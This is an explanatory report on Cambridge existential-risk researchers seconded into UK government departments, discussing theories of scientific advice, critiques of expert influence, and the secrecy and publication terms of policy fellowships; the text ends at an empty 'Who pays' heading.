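# Existential-Risk Researchers in Government: Secondments, Advisory Posts and Their Effect on Policy

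## What it means to embed an academic in government

Some academics who study threats to human survival spend months or years working inside government. In October 2023 two of them, Lalitha Sundaram and Alexandru Marcoci, won Policy Fellowships from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the largest public funder of research in the UK. Both worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Sundaram, a biologist by training, went to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the UK's foreign ministry, to work on arms control. Marcoci went to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to work on the future of online regulation. Each fellowship was to last 18 months. Cambridge researchers won four fellowships in that round (CSER, 2023). The other two fellows, Flavio Toxværd and Susie Hulley, went to the competition regulator and the Ministry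 of Justice respectively.

UKRI placed 44 academics that autumn. According to *Dr Alexandru Marcoci awarded UKRI Policy Fellowship* (2023), an announcement by his Cambridge college, Clare Hall, they went to 21 government departments and five What Works Centres, which gather evidence on which public programmes succeed. Most of the fellowships on UKRI's full list cover everyday government business, such as land tax in Wales, homelessness and how driverless cars will change police work. None of the 44 titles contains the words "existential risk". Sundaram and Marcoci entered government to help with subjects their departments already handled, and whatever they knew about human extinction had to be useful for that work.

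In a secondment, an academic works for a government body for a limited time while remaining employed by a university. An academic on a funded secondment to a department or similar body is called a policy fellow, and the officials the fellow works with are the host team. "Embedded adviser" is a broader term for any researcher who works inside a government team instead of advising it from outside.

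### Existential risk and the case for going to governments

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent collapse of civilisation. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people but left societies able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe and not an existential one.

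Usage of the terms "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" varies. Congress put both into American law in December 2022. The statute limits existential risk to outcomes that end in extinction, and defines global catastrophic risks as events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples of threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and the misuse of emerging technologies. The statute also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate an assessment of these risks and to report to Congress every ten years.

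CSER is one of the research centres that grew up around the subject. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, founded it in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. CSER's *About us* lists its main subjects as biological risks, environmental risks, risks from artificial intelligence and the management of extreme technological risk. Since 2023 it has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. At an anniversary panel with Sundaram, written up in CSER (2021), Tallinn recalled that the three founders had wanted different things: a centre with strong links to the UK government, one that would raise the topic's profile in the world, and one for deep academic research. The write-up ends with the open question of how many of the centre's researchers wanted to be professors and how many wanted to work within governments or campaigning organisations,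 a choice that a secondment lets a researcher put off.

Existential-risk researchers want governments to act because states make treaties, regulate, plan for emergencies and control large budgets. A journal article on engineered pathogens makes nobody safer until someone with such powers uses it. Rios Rojas, Richards and colleagues (2024), in *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk*, call existential risk studies an "action-oriented discipline" for which policy impact is an essential part of the work. They also acknowledge that policy work takes time away from the publications on which academic careers depend, and that it often achieves little, or achieves something that nobody can trace or credit.

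Most of the cases described are attempts to influence government from outside. CSER researchers sent written evidence on AI to a House of Lords committee, presented recommendations to the Cabinet Office from prepared scripts, and ran workshops on the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. They also helped draft a bill on the welfare of future generations, which passed the House of Lords but ran out of time in the Commons.

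It is hard to judge from the centre's own account how much all this has achieved. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk*, a web page on the impact of its research, credits CSER with leading governments and AI companies worldwide to introduce measures against existential risk. The wording closely follows a case study that CSER submitted to the Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades university research. *Government and academia* (2026), by McAlary, Grama and Sigdel of the Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that higher grades in that exercise bring a university more income. The people making the claim therefore had a reason to put it strongly, though it may still be true.

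Researchers who study such efforts use the term "science-policy interface" for the people, posts and procedures that bring research to policymakers and policymakers' questions to researchers. *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy* (Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues, 2013) treats these interfaces as social processes, ranging from formal international institutions to informal conversations between two people. A secondment has formal and informal elements, because it is an official post that gives a researcher many chances to talk informally with policymakers.

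### Routes into government

Secondment is one of several ways for academics to work with government. The Government Office for Science's *Routes for academic engagement with Government* directs academics to calls for evidence, exchange schemes, advisory councils and ordinary civil service jobs, among other options. The table compares the usual arrangements for money, accountability and access across six routes, though individual posts vary.

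| Route | Who pays | Whom the researcher answers to | What the researcher can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | Often a research council or other outside funder; sometimes the host department | The host team for daily work; the university as employer | The host team's working papers, as far as security clearance and the secondment agreement allow |
| Permanent civil service post | The department | A line manager and, up the hierarchy, a minister | Whatever the job requires, which may include draft advice to ministers |
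| Part-time directorship in a government body | Usually that body, for the days worked | The head of the body on government days; the university on the others | Internal plans and papers in the director's own area |
| Expert council | The university, as part of the normal salary; government may add a fee or expenses | The council's chair, for independent advice | Papers that officials circulate, and the council's own discussions |
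| Evidence to parliament | The university or a research grant | The committee, for the accuracy of the evidence; nobody in a department | The published call for evidence and other public documents |
| Officials' visits to universities | The official's department pays the official; universities or research funders support the scheme | The university | Whatever the visiting official is free to tell |

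People with more access to a department's deliberations tend to have less independence. An academic who writes to a parliamentary committee may say anything defensible and publish it the same day, but has to guess what the department is considering. A permanent official may know exactly, but cannot discuss it in public. Secondment is meant to let an academic see the problem as an official does while keeping the university post, and how far it succeeds depends on the contract.

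The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council funded Sundaram's CSER fellowship, and the Economic and Social Research Council funded Marcoci's. Outside funding lowers the cost to a department of accepting an academic, but it may also give the department less reason to support them once they arrive. Interviewees told McAlary and colleagues that one-off, opportunistic placements can disappoint because the academic gets none of the support that a structured scheme provides.

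UKRI's scheme began as a pilot in 2021 and more than doubled in size in 2023. The 2026 round offered 50 places across 26 hosts, according to ADR UK's *Funding opportunities from UKRI* (2026). UKRI's *Policy fellows* describes an initial three months in which fellow and host design the research together. Some departments also run their own programmes. The science and technology department, Marcoci's host, launched its Expert Exchange Programme in 2023, with induction training and a written problem statement for each secondee.

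An expert council takes up much less of its members' time. Departments usually recruit members by open competition. The council meets, reads what officials have prepared and gives a view. A looser version is the college of experts, a pool of specialists from whom a department can commission short pieces of work. McAlary and colleagues note that some departments now invite former policy fellows into their colleges, which maintains contact after the secondment ends.

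Some schemes with confusingly similar names instead give officials access to academics. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy has run a "policy fellowship" since 2011, but its fellows are senior policymakers who meet with academics over two years. A newer scheme from the government's Open Innovation Team paired 20 civil servants from 12 departments with academics in 2025, according to the UK government's *Applications now open for OIT's 2026 Policy Fellowship* (2026). Academics in such pairings learn what concerns officials but don't see their paperwork.

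One person can use several routes into government at once. In September 2023, a month before the fellowship began, Sundaram joined the new UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, the University of Cambridge reported. The council advises ministers and officials on the safe use of engineering biology, and its first task was to support work on how to govern DNA-based technology. Sundaram's work in each post presumably helped with the other. The overlap makes the effect of the secondment harder to measure, because either post, both or neither may have contributed to a change in British biosecurity policy after 2023.

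### From a minister's question to a decision

What an embedded adviser can influence depends on how the department makes decisions. For example, a minister might read about a laboratory accident abroad and ask whether British firms that sell made-to-order DNA should have to check who their customers are.

The question goes to a policy team, the officials who cover the subject. They find out what the law already requires, consult lawyers, economists and scientists, and talk to companies and other departments with an interest. They then draw up a short list of options: leave things alone, issue voluntary guidance, or legislate. The UK government's guidelines on scientific advice present the process as a cycle in which officials define the issue, understand the situation, develop and assess options, implement and monitor the policy, and evaluate and adapt it. In practice, officials often skip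 stages or do them in the wrong order.

The team then writes a submission, the document in which civil servants formally advise a minister and ask for a decision. According to the Institute for Government's guide for ministers, *Decision making* (2023), a submission usually explains why the minister has to decide, gives several options with their risks and benefits, and makes a recommendation, with the supporting evidence in an annex. Other parts of the department have to agree to it before the minister sees it. Civil Service World's *Submissions of authority* describes a "sign-off gauntlet" that pushes the department towards a single view. This process may soften, shorten or remove a sentence that a scientist wrote in week one.

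The submission next goes to the minister's private office, the small team of civil servants that handles the minister's papers and diary. Special advisers, who are the minister's political appointees, may add comments. The minister then decides, weighing the science alongside other factors. *Engaging with UK Government* (2021), a guide for academics from the Bennett School of Public Policy, lists party position, public mood and media attention among them, and warns that evidence rarely trumps them all. If the minister decides to legislate, colleagues in other departments and eventually parliament must also agree. In foreign affairs, a decision may settle only what British diplomats will argue for, and other governments can still refuse.

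An embedded adviser joins the work early, while the policy team is framing the question and collecting options. In the DNA case, the adviser might tell the team that a check on customers would miss dangerous orders split between several suppliers, or might propose a fourth option. The adviser may also comment on the draft submission or write part of the annex. Senior officials sign off the advice, and the minister makes the decision.

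Early involvement matters a good deal, because ministers seldom pick an option that the submission leaves out. Outsiders can contribute at that stage only if somebody asks them, and there may be no time to ask. When a decision is made within a day, only experts already in the building or on the phone can influence it. Tracey Crouch, a minister at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport from 2015 to 2018, told the Institute for Government that a conversation in the morning could lead to a recommendation in the afternoon and a decision by the evening.

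The same arrangement makes the adviser's influence hard to see afterwards. Departments rarely publish submissions, and several people have usually rewritten the text before it reaches the minister. An adviser who talks a team out of a bad option in its first week leaves almost no trace. Sometimes research has an instrumental outcome, meaning a direct, traceable change in a policy or practice. Often the most that anyone can show is a conceptual outcome, meaning that officials understand the problem differently but no particular decision can be linked to that change.

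### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence settles whether embedding works. Theories of scientific advice address why working closely with officials should help and when it might compromise the adviser. Contracts and scheme rules show what a fellow may see, say and publish, but not whether anyone used those permissions.

Case reports describe what particular researchers did in arms control, online regulation, AI institutes and senior advisory posts, and any decisions that followed. The researchers or their employers often write these reports, so a change that the host department confirms should count for more than one that only the fellow describes. Interviews and other testimony record what officials and academics believe helped or hindered their work. Programme evaluations cover whole cohorts, so readers can check whether a success was typical, but unless they include a comparison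 group, they cannot show what the departments would have done without the fellows.

Experiments can supply that comparison. A researcher gives evidence to randomly chosen officials, withholds it from others and compares what the two groups do. Such a trial tests whether research changes officials' choices, which is a narrower question than whether an embedded academic changes them.

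## Theories of scientific advice and what they predict for existential risk

Governments receive far more research than they use, and for about fifty years social scientists have tried to explain what determines which research gets used. Five of their theories bear on secondment. They disagree about whether moving an expert closer to officials improves or worsens the advice, so evidence from secondments could in principle distinguish between them.

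### Five accounts of how experts influence policy

Nathan Caplan, a social psychologist at the University of Michigan, interviewed 204 senior US federal officials in the early 1970s about their use of social science. In *The Two-Communities Theory and Knowledge Utilization* (1979), he argued that researchers and policymakers live in separate worlds, with different values, rewards and languages. If these differences keep research out of policy, secondments should help, because academics learn officials' vocabulary and work to their shorter deadlines. The academics' rewards would not change, because universities would still promote them for publications. Caplan also distinguished small administrative decisions, to which officials apply particular findings, from large questions, where research changes how officials think. Existential risk is one of the large questions, so embedded advisers should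 mostly influence how officials think about it, rather than supply findings for particular decisions.

The theory has critics. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, a later re-examination, notes that academics produce far more research than policymakers want and that scholars disagree about why. If officials don't want the research, placing an academic in their office makes it easier to obtain but doesn't address their lack of interest.

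Peter Haas, a political scientist, was more interested in groups of experts than in individuals. *Introduction* (Haas 1992), which opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in their domain. Its members share values, tests for valid knowledge, beliefs about what causes a problem, and practices for dealing with it.

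On this account, experts gain influence when officials are uncertain. Officials who hear that the ozone layer is thinning may not know what causes it or where their country's interest lies, and they often ask experts only after a crisis. The experts explain the causes, rule out some options and may persuade a state to redefine its interests. Their influence lasts longer if members of the community get posts in ministries and international secretariats. Haas expected people in such posts to behave differently from ordinary bureaucrats, because their shared beliefs would outweigh the pressure to tell senior policymakers what they wanted to hear. A policy fellowship is a small, temporary version of such a post. Haas also allowed that politicians sometimes want experts to justify a policy they have already chosen and to share the blame if it fails.

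The same special issue contains the nearest precedent for existential risk. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) traced how a community of American experts developed the idea of nuclear arms control. The US government adopted the idea as a basis for negotiations with the Soviet Union, and the agreement limiting anti-ballistic missiles grew out of it. Leaders had no past nuclear war to learn from, so their expectations depended on the experts' theories and abstract models. The community consisted of several factions that shared some common ground against various rivals, which suggests that experts can have influence without agreeing on everything.

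This is encouraging for existential-risk researchers, but it is one success, and both superpowers had their own reasons, including cost, to limit missile defences. The wider literature also did little to show how typical the case was. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research on epistemic communities had focused on groups of scientists and on single cases.

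Roger Pielke Jr.'s *The Honest Broker* (2007) describes four roles that experts can take once officials are listening. A pure scientist only publishes research, and a science arbiter answers officials' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for one option, while an honest broker sets out the whole range, including options the expert dislikes, and leaves the choice to the decision-maker. When people share a goal and the facts are clear, as when a tornado is approaching a town, factual answers are enough. When values conflict or the facts are uncertain, an expert who claims only to report the science may be promoting a policy, which Pielke calls stealth issue advocacy.

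A fellow who works on existential risk faces both uncertain facts and conflicting values, and so has to choose between advocacy and brokering. Researchers who see their discipline as action-oriented may well lean towards advocacy. Pielke also thought that a committee with varied views could act as an honest broker more easily than one person, which counts against relying on a single secondee.

David Guston's *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001) describes bodies that work between science and politics. These bodies produce things both sides can use, such as an agreed assessment, involve people from both sides along with professional mediators, and answer separately to each side. The separate accountability matters most for a secondment. A body that answered only to politicians could end up supplying findings that suit them, and politicians might stop listening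 to one that answered only to scientists. A secondment involves one academic rather than an organisation, but a fellowship with a university employer and a host department has both lines of accountability on paper. Guston's theory implies that a secondment will go wrong when either line is weak, for instance if the department decides everything the fellow may publish, or if the university gives no credit for work that never appears in a journal.

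John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington in the late 1970s and concluded that policy change depends a lot on timing. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists refine over years, and politics, including elections and the public mood. A policy window is a brief chance to join the three. Some windows open on a schedule, with a budget or the renewal of a law, and others open after a disaster. Kingdon found that politicians and their appointees mostly set the agenda, while academics and career officials have more influence over the alternatives considered. On this theory, a fellow's success would depend heavily on whether a window opened during the fellow's 18 months.

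### What makes existential risk a hard case

Nobody has observed a human extinction, so estimates of the total risk rest on judgement. Officials who worry about an engineered pandemic, for example, can count only laboratory accidents and past epidemics, and must extrapolate from these to something far worse. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) cites three prominent estimates for this century: one in six from the philosopher Toby Ord, more than one in four from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and one in two from Martin Rees, CSER's co-founder, whose figure covers collapse as well as extinction. An embedded adviser can explain these estimates to a minister but has no agreed figure to offer. The lack of data is also a problem for Haas's theory, because the experts may have no shared test for deciding which estimate is better.

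The benefits of reducing existential risk come late and may go unnoticed. A minister who spends money now to prevent a catastrophe in 2070 gives up something voters want today, and the voters of 2070 will not see what was prevented. *Building a Science-Policy Interface for tackling the Global Governance* (Rios Rojas, Payne and colleagues, 2023), a CSER report, identifies short political cycles as a major obstacle. Governments tend to treat planning for extreme risks as desirable but not urgent, and take the risks seriously only in hindsight. This is a particular problem for anyone waiting for one of Kingdon's policy windows, because disasters open them but an extinction would leave nobody to use one. Researchers must therefore rely on smaller shocks, such as COVID-19, and hope that the lessons carry over to existential risks.

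The report adds three difficulties. The research is young, so its supporters cannot claim very solid conclusions. Officials do not ask for it, because hardly any department has catastrophic risks as a category on its agenda. And governments already struggle with ordinary risks, which compete for the same attention. A secondment might help with the lack of demand, since a fellow can apply the research to a question the host team already has, but it does not make the research more mature or more certain.

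Some findings are also dangerous to publish. An account of how to make a pathogen more transmissible might help an official write better rules, but it might also help somebody build a weapon. A fellow with security clearance can explain such a finding in private, which is perhaps the best argument for secondment specific to this field. But other scientists cannot check a claim they have never seen, which weakens the accountability to science that Guston thought essential. Secrecy also makes it hard for anyone outside the department to tell an honest broker from an advocate.

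### Sundaram on steering science

Sundaram's chapter *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023) objects to the common view that governments must either leave scientists alone or control them from above. Bertrand Russell wanted a world government with a monopoly on military force. More recently, Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" compared new technologies to balls drawn from an urn, one of which might by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. The few remedies Bostrom thought workable included stronger surveillance and a global authority capable of decisive action. Leaving the risk to the market is no better, since no insurer could pay out after human extinction.

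Sundaram proposes to think of governance as everything that shapes and steers technology, not just regulation but also how universities train scientists, whose money laboratories accept and what professional societies expect of their members. The best-known example is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. Biologists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms voluntarily agreed to put off some experiments, then met there to write safety guidelines, which became the basis of much of the regulation that followed. Yet the participants included about 150 molecular biologists and only one bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy.

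Another example comes from Sundaram's interviews with people who do biology in community laboratories, outside universities and companies. Many of these laboratories screen their members, require them to follow a code of ethics and encourage them to work in groups. Both cases are good evidence that scientists govern themselves. They are weaker evidence that self-governance prevents catastrophes, because nobody knows whether any would have happened without it, and because community biologists, as Sundaram points out, have a strong incentive to be seen to behave responsibly.

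The argument about secondment rests on the difference between being "an authority" on a subject and being "in authority" over it. Scientists understand the technology, but the policymakers who make the rules do not always understand it. A technology is also easiest to steer early on, when people know least about its effects, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Sundaram concludes that policymakers need to hear from a varied group of scientists at every stage.

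The chapter suggests that the office that implements the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) could ask institutions to nominate practising scientists for the treaty's yearly Meeting of Experts, so that the same few specialists in risky research do not attend every time. By this reasoning, one biologist in a ministry is a poor substitute for many biologists, but may be well placed to get others invited.

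### CSER's interface group

CSER had meanwhile tried to bring researchers and policymakers together without moving anyone into government. The two sides were meant to write policy recommendations together, according to CSER's *A Science Policy Interface for GCR*. With money from the Templeton Foundation, the centre recruited 31 people, including Sundaram, from universities, UN bodies, think tanks and other organisations. They held an online workshop in October 2021, five monthly meetings in early 2022 and a second workshop in Cambridge that October. Fifteen members and five guests attended the Cambridge workshop. One idea from the project was a Chief Risk Officer in the UN Secretary-General's office, whose work would be 80% prevention and 20% mitigation.

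CSER reports that the group built trust between academics and policymakers, raised awareness of catastrophic risks and amplified views from the Global South. Much of the evidence comes from a survey answered by 20 of the 31 members. Respondents were judging a project they belonged to, and members who had lost interest were probably less likely to reply.

Sundaram and at least two other members of the group also co-wrote *Hazards with escalation potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), which examined what drives global and existential catastrophes. The UN's disaster-risk office published the report with CSER and two other organisations. The group's members might have written it anyway, and publishing a report is not the same as changing policy.

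The group met Guston's condition of having members from both sides, but not his condition of accountability, because it answered to no government. An official who liked an idea at the workshop could forget it afterwards, whereas a fellow working in government would still be there to raise it again. CSER's summary calls the approach "one tool among many".

### The case against expert steering

The most searching criticism of the field came from inside it. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then a leading centre for the subject, and Luke Kemp was at CSER when they wrote "Democratising Risk". They want people to study extinction, but they object to letting a small group with unusual values decide what counts as a catastrophe and then advise governments on how to avoid it.

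To say that something threatens humanity's "potential", one has to know which futures are worth having. Bostrom's influential early work centred on technological maturity. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, a judgement few people are likely to share. Later definitions leave "potential" or "value" open, which sounds more neutral, but researchers still have to decide what the term means before they can rank any risks, and readers may not notice when they do.

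When data are scarce, conclusions depend heavily on who makes the judgements. Cremer and Kemp describe a field clustered in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, dominated at its highest levels by analytic moral philosophers and dependent on a few very rich donors for much of its money. By December 2021 they had counted $196 million in grants from one foundation, Open Philanthropy, for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks. If such a field is wrong, its members are likely to be wrong in the same direction, and few people around them will be in a position to correct them.

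Mistakes could do serious harm because fear of extinction can justify almost any measure. The paper's main historical example is American nuclear policy, in which the threat of sudden war led to deep secrecy and gave the president sole power to launch an attack. Cremer and Kemp worry that governments could similarly use warnings about existential risk to justify emergency powers and mass surveillance. They count "epistemic security", the protection of a society's ability to form and share reliable beliefs, among the field's appeals to security, so their warning is relevant to online regulation as well as to weapons. They would put the field's policy recommendations before deliberative assemblies and seek the approval of ordinary citizens.

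Cremer and Kemp anticipate the objection that scholars only write and leave the decisions to others. They answer that researchers in the field are deliberately acquiring influence, and name the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that brings the researchers' advice to the British government. Another objection is that almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, whatever else they value. Cremer and Kemp largely concede this and recommend separating the study of extinction from arguments about the ideal future. American law defines existential risk as extinction only, which suggests that legislators can take up the subject without Bostrom's philosophy.

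Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley went further in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention, even without considering the vast number of people who might live in the far future. Their argument answers much of the objection about values but not the objection about evidence, because someone still has to estimate the probability of the catastrophe for a cost-benefit analysis.

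Other replies question the paper's fairness to its targets and the effectiveness of its remedy. Cremer and Kemp treat Bostrom's essay on vulnerability as close to a policy recommendation, but Sundaram emphasises that Bostrom spelled out the drawbacks of surveillance and conceded that it might not be desirable overall. The paper's case for wider participation relies partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the most able individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial and does not support such conclusions about society. A citizens' assembly could also hardly deliberate in public on a finding too dangerous to publish, or within the few hours a minister sometimes has.

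The objection about definitions matters least for academics on secondment. Sundaram's host department could work on arms control without a theory of humanity's potential. The objection about money is also weaker for these academics than for donor-funded staff in government, because public research councils paid for both CSER fellowships. It still has some force, since private donors helped to build the centre where the fellows had been working.

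The worry about a narrow range of views applies to secondees because they help choose the options a minister sees. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". Voters can remove the minister, but they will not learn what a fellow persuaded the team to leave out. Sending every draft to a citizens' assembly would be impractical, but a fellow can at least state the moral and factual assumptions behind a piece of advice and ask the host team to consult someone who does not share them.

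### Predictions that evidence could test

1. Teams that host a fellow will use more academic research than similar teams without one, and the difference will show mostly in how officials describe a problem (Caplan). If it makes no difference, lack of demand was probably the real obstacle.
2. Fellows from the same research community will give similar advice in different departments and keep to it when senior officials would prefer something else (Haas). Policy should also move further towards the community's view in countries where its members hold such posts than in countries where they do not.
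3. The list of options will grow while an honest broker is in the team, and shrink towards the fellow's favourites if the fellow is an advocate (Pielke). Successive drafts of a submission would show which, if a department released them.
4. Secondments will achieve more when the university gives credit for policy work and the department allows the fellow to publish than when either condition is missing (Guston).
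5. Traceable decisions will cluster around treaty reviews, new bills and crises, and able fellows in quiet periods will have few to show (Kingdon).
6. After a successful secondment, officials will consult more scientists, and different ones, than they did before (Sundaram).
7. Given the same brief, fellows from existential-risk centres will recommend different priorities from other specialists in the subject (Cremer and Kemp). If the two groups' advice turns out much the same, there is less reason to worry about where the fellows come from.

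## The terms of a secondment

Before a policy fellow starts work, the university, the department and the funder agree in writing what the fellow may read and publish, and whose instructions the fellow follows. The published terms of the two CSER fellowships are in a role description for each post, the 2023 call for applications and a model contract. UKRI told applicants in the call to expect minor changes to the model contract, so the agreements that Sundaram and Marcoci signed may differ from it.

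### Time, place and clearance

Both posts were to run in three phases. In the three-month inception phase, the fellow would stay at the university, work on the fellowship two days a week (0.4 of full time) and design the project with the host team. They would then spend 12 months on placement in the department, working three to five days a week. Finally, they would return to the university for three months, again working two days a week on the fellowship, to publish and to share what they had learned on the placement.

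The first and last phases each last three months at 40% of full time, equivalent to 1.2 months of full-time work. The placement lasts 12 months at 60% to 100% of full time, equivalent to 7.2 to 12 months. The total is 9.6 to 14.4 months of full-time work spread over 18 months. UKRI reserves 5% of the placement for training, evaluation and events with other fellows, which leaves the department with the equivalent of 6.8 to 11.4 months of full-time work.

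According to UKRI's descriptions of the two posts, the Foreign Office set stricter conditions for the arms control post than the technology department did for the online regulation post. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport had advertised the online regulation post before the government moved its technology work to the department that hosted Marcoci.

| | Arms control | Online regulation |
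|---|---|---|
| Host team | Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit | Security and online harms team, cyber team or both, plus the chief scientific adviser's team |
| Clearance | Security Check | Baseline Personnel Security Standard |
| Office attendance | 40% to 60% of working time, in London | At least twice a week, in London or Manchester |
| Residence | Two years, including 12 continuous months in the UK in the previous five years | No rule stated |
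| Non-UK nationals | Had to contact the Foreign Office's security staff before applying | No rule stated |
| Review before publication | All publications | "In some cases" |

The Baseline Personnel Security Standard is the ordinary check on people who work in government. It covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions. The department expected it to take four to six weeks. A Security Check also covers the applicant's finances and any records held by the Security Service, and it allows regular access to material classified as secret. Under the model contract, the fellowship ends immediately if the fellow loses clearance.

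The Foreign Office did not require applicants to be British, but it warned that those from abroad, or with close ties to the area they would work on, might be unable to see the necessary material, "making a successful fellowship impossible". Clearance also limits what fellows can share with their universities. UKRI requires every early-career fellow to have a senior colleague as a mentor, but mentors get no clearance and cannot read everything the fellow reads.

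A full-time arms control fellow would spend two or three days a week in the building. Under the same rule, a fellow working 0.6 of full time would spend between 1.2 and 1.8 days there. The Foreign Office said it brought academics inside because good ideas from outside often miss the moment when diplomats could use them. Someone in the office one day a week will still miss many of those moments. If managers applied the technology department's minimum to part-timers unchanged, a fellow working three days a week would be in the office for two of them.

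### Instructions, secrecy and conflicts of interest

Under the model contract from UKRI (2023), the university pays the fellow's salary and carries out performance reviews, but the fellow must follow instructions only from the department, through a line manager there. The department, the university or UKRI can end the fellowship for any reason, with perhaps a month's notice. The line of accountability to the university, one of Guston's two, concerns employment and has little to do with the fellow's advice.

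The fellow must also observe the Civil Service Code, whose four values are integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Objectivity means basing advice on the evidence and presenting the options accurately, which is close to what Pielke asks of an honest broker. Impartiality means serving governments of any party equally well. The department's policies on political activity, hospitality and later jobs also apply, so an academic who has campaigned on a subject may have to stop during the secondment.

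Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, it is a crime for Crown servants and government contractors to disclose certain kinds of information without authority, including information about defence, intelligence and international relations. In most cases the disclosure must also be damaging. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The contract's confidentiality clause is wider. It covers any confidential information the fellow receives, damaging or not, and the fellow may disclose it only with the department's written permission. Information that is already public does not count as confidential.

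Fellows complete a conflict-of-interest form before their appointment. The Economic and Social Research Council, which ran the scheme's pilot round, told applicants to avoid even the perception of a conflict as far as they could (ESRC, 2021). If a conflict emerges later, whoever notices it must tell the other parties in writing. The parties then try to manage it, and the fellowship must end if they cannot. An existential-risk researcher might well have something to declare, such as a grant from a donor who lobbies on AI, or a seat on another advisory body, like Sundaram's on the UK Biosecurity Leadership Council.

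### How sensitivity review works

A sensitivity review is a department's check of a fellow's text for official or damaging information before publication. For the arms control post, the Foreign Office laid down this procedure:

1. The fellow consults the Foreign Office before disclosing official information or publishing anything liable to affect the government's relations with other countries.
2. A contact chosen by the Foreign Office reads every publication before the fellow submits it, and therefore before a journal's own reviewers do.
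3. The fellow must change the text if it breaches the Official Secrets Act or a confidentiality agreement, if it could disclose sensitive, classified or personal information, or if it could affect the government's relations with other countries.
4. In all other cases the fellow may decline the changes and publish.

Suppose a fellow writes an article saying that the yearly meetings on the BTWC achieve very little. The Foreign Office cannot demand a more favourable assessment just because this one is embarrassing. If the article adds that an ally privately opposes reform, the fellow has to remove that sentence. The case is harder if the article argues, from public sources alone, that another state is hiding a weapons programme. This reveals no secret, but it could affect relations with that state, so the Foreign Office could insist on a change.

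The Foreign Office set no deadline for the review and no specific procedure for disagreements. The model contract has only a general dispute process, which starts with talks between senior staff, then moves to mediation and finally to court. Few academics would take a disagreement over a paragraph to court.

The online regulation post came with no list of grounds for refusing publication. UKRI told applicants that the host would have to clear work before publication in some cases, and that all hosts were committed to helping fellows publish. The fellow would have to agree a process with the line manager. A Foreign Office fellow faces more scrutiny but knows the grounds on which the department can refuse publication.

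Work the fellow produces for the department as part of the agreed project belongs to the Crown, and neither the fellow nor the university may publish it unless the government releases it under an open licence. The fellow also gives up moral rights in this work, including the right to be named as the author. Articles, books and blog posts that draw on the experience belong to the university, or jointly to the university and the department if an official co-wrote them. The university also owns any models and methods the fellow develops. A briefing that changed a minister's mind might therefore never be published, or might be published without the fellow's name, which is one reason instrumental outcomes are so hard to trace to a fellow.

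Several duties continue after the post ends. The fellow must return the department's papers and delete any copies. In the online regulation post, access to government datasets ended with the job, so the fellow might be unable to rerun an analysis if a journal's reviewer asked for one. The model contract leaves blank how many years confidentiality lasts, but duties under the Official Secrets Act do not expire. For up to seven years, the fellow must also tell the department about any key impacts of the fellowship. Those reports would be useful evidence on whether embedding works, but the contract does not require the department to publish them.

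### What the terms do to academic independence

The exception for foreign relations gives the Foreign Office wide discretion. Nearly everything an arms control fellow learns concerns other countries, and the test is only whether a passage *could* affect relations with one of them. The reviewer works for the department that the article may criticise. A fellow who hopes to be invited back may also drop an awkward passage before anyone asks, leaving no record of the change. The department has other leverage over fellows. Its staff interview the shortlisted candidates, and it can end a fellowship at once if a senior official reasonably believes that the fellow's behaviour is likely to seriously harm the department's reputation.

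The first argument for the terms is that they make access possible. No foreign ministry would show its papers to an academic who was free to publish them, so the realistic alternative is an outsider who never sees them. The listed grounds also protect the fellow, because they do not include mere disagreement. The department does not pay the fellow and has no say over promotion at the university. The parties also promise not to sue the fellow over the agreement except for fraud or wilful misconduct. Existential-risk researchers may welcome a second reader for their more dangerous findings, though a diplomat checking for offence to allies may not recognise information that could help someone make a pathogen.

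On balance, the terms restrict what a fellow can tell the public much more than what a fellow can tell officials. The Civil Service Code requires honest advice, even when it is unwelcome, although a department that dislikes the advice can still give notice to end the secondment. The restrictions mostly affect outside readers, who cannot know whether an article mentions no problem because the fellow found none or because the Foreign Office objected. It would help if fellows stated in the article that a department had reviewed it.

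The documents cannot show how officials apply these rules. The Foreign Office might return drafts within three days or three months, and it might never have demanded a change. Finding out would require the fellows' own accounts, or drafts from before and after review.

### Who pays

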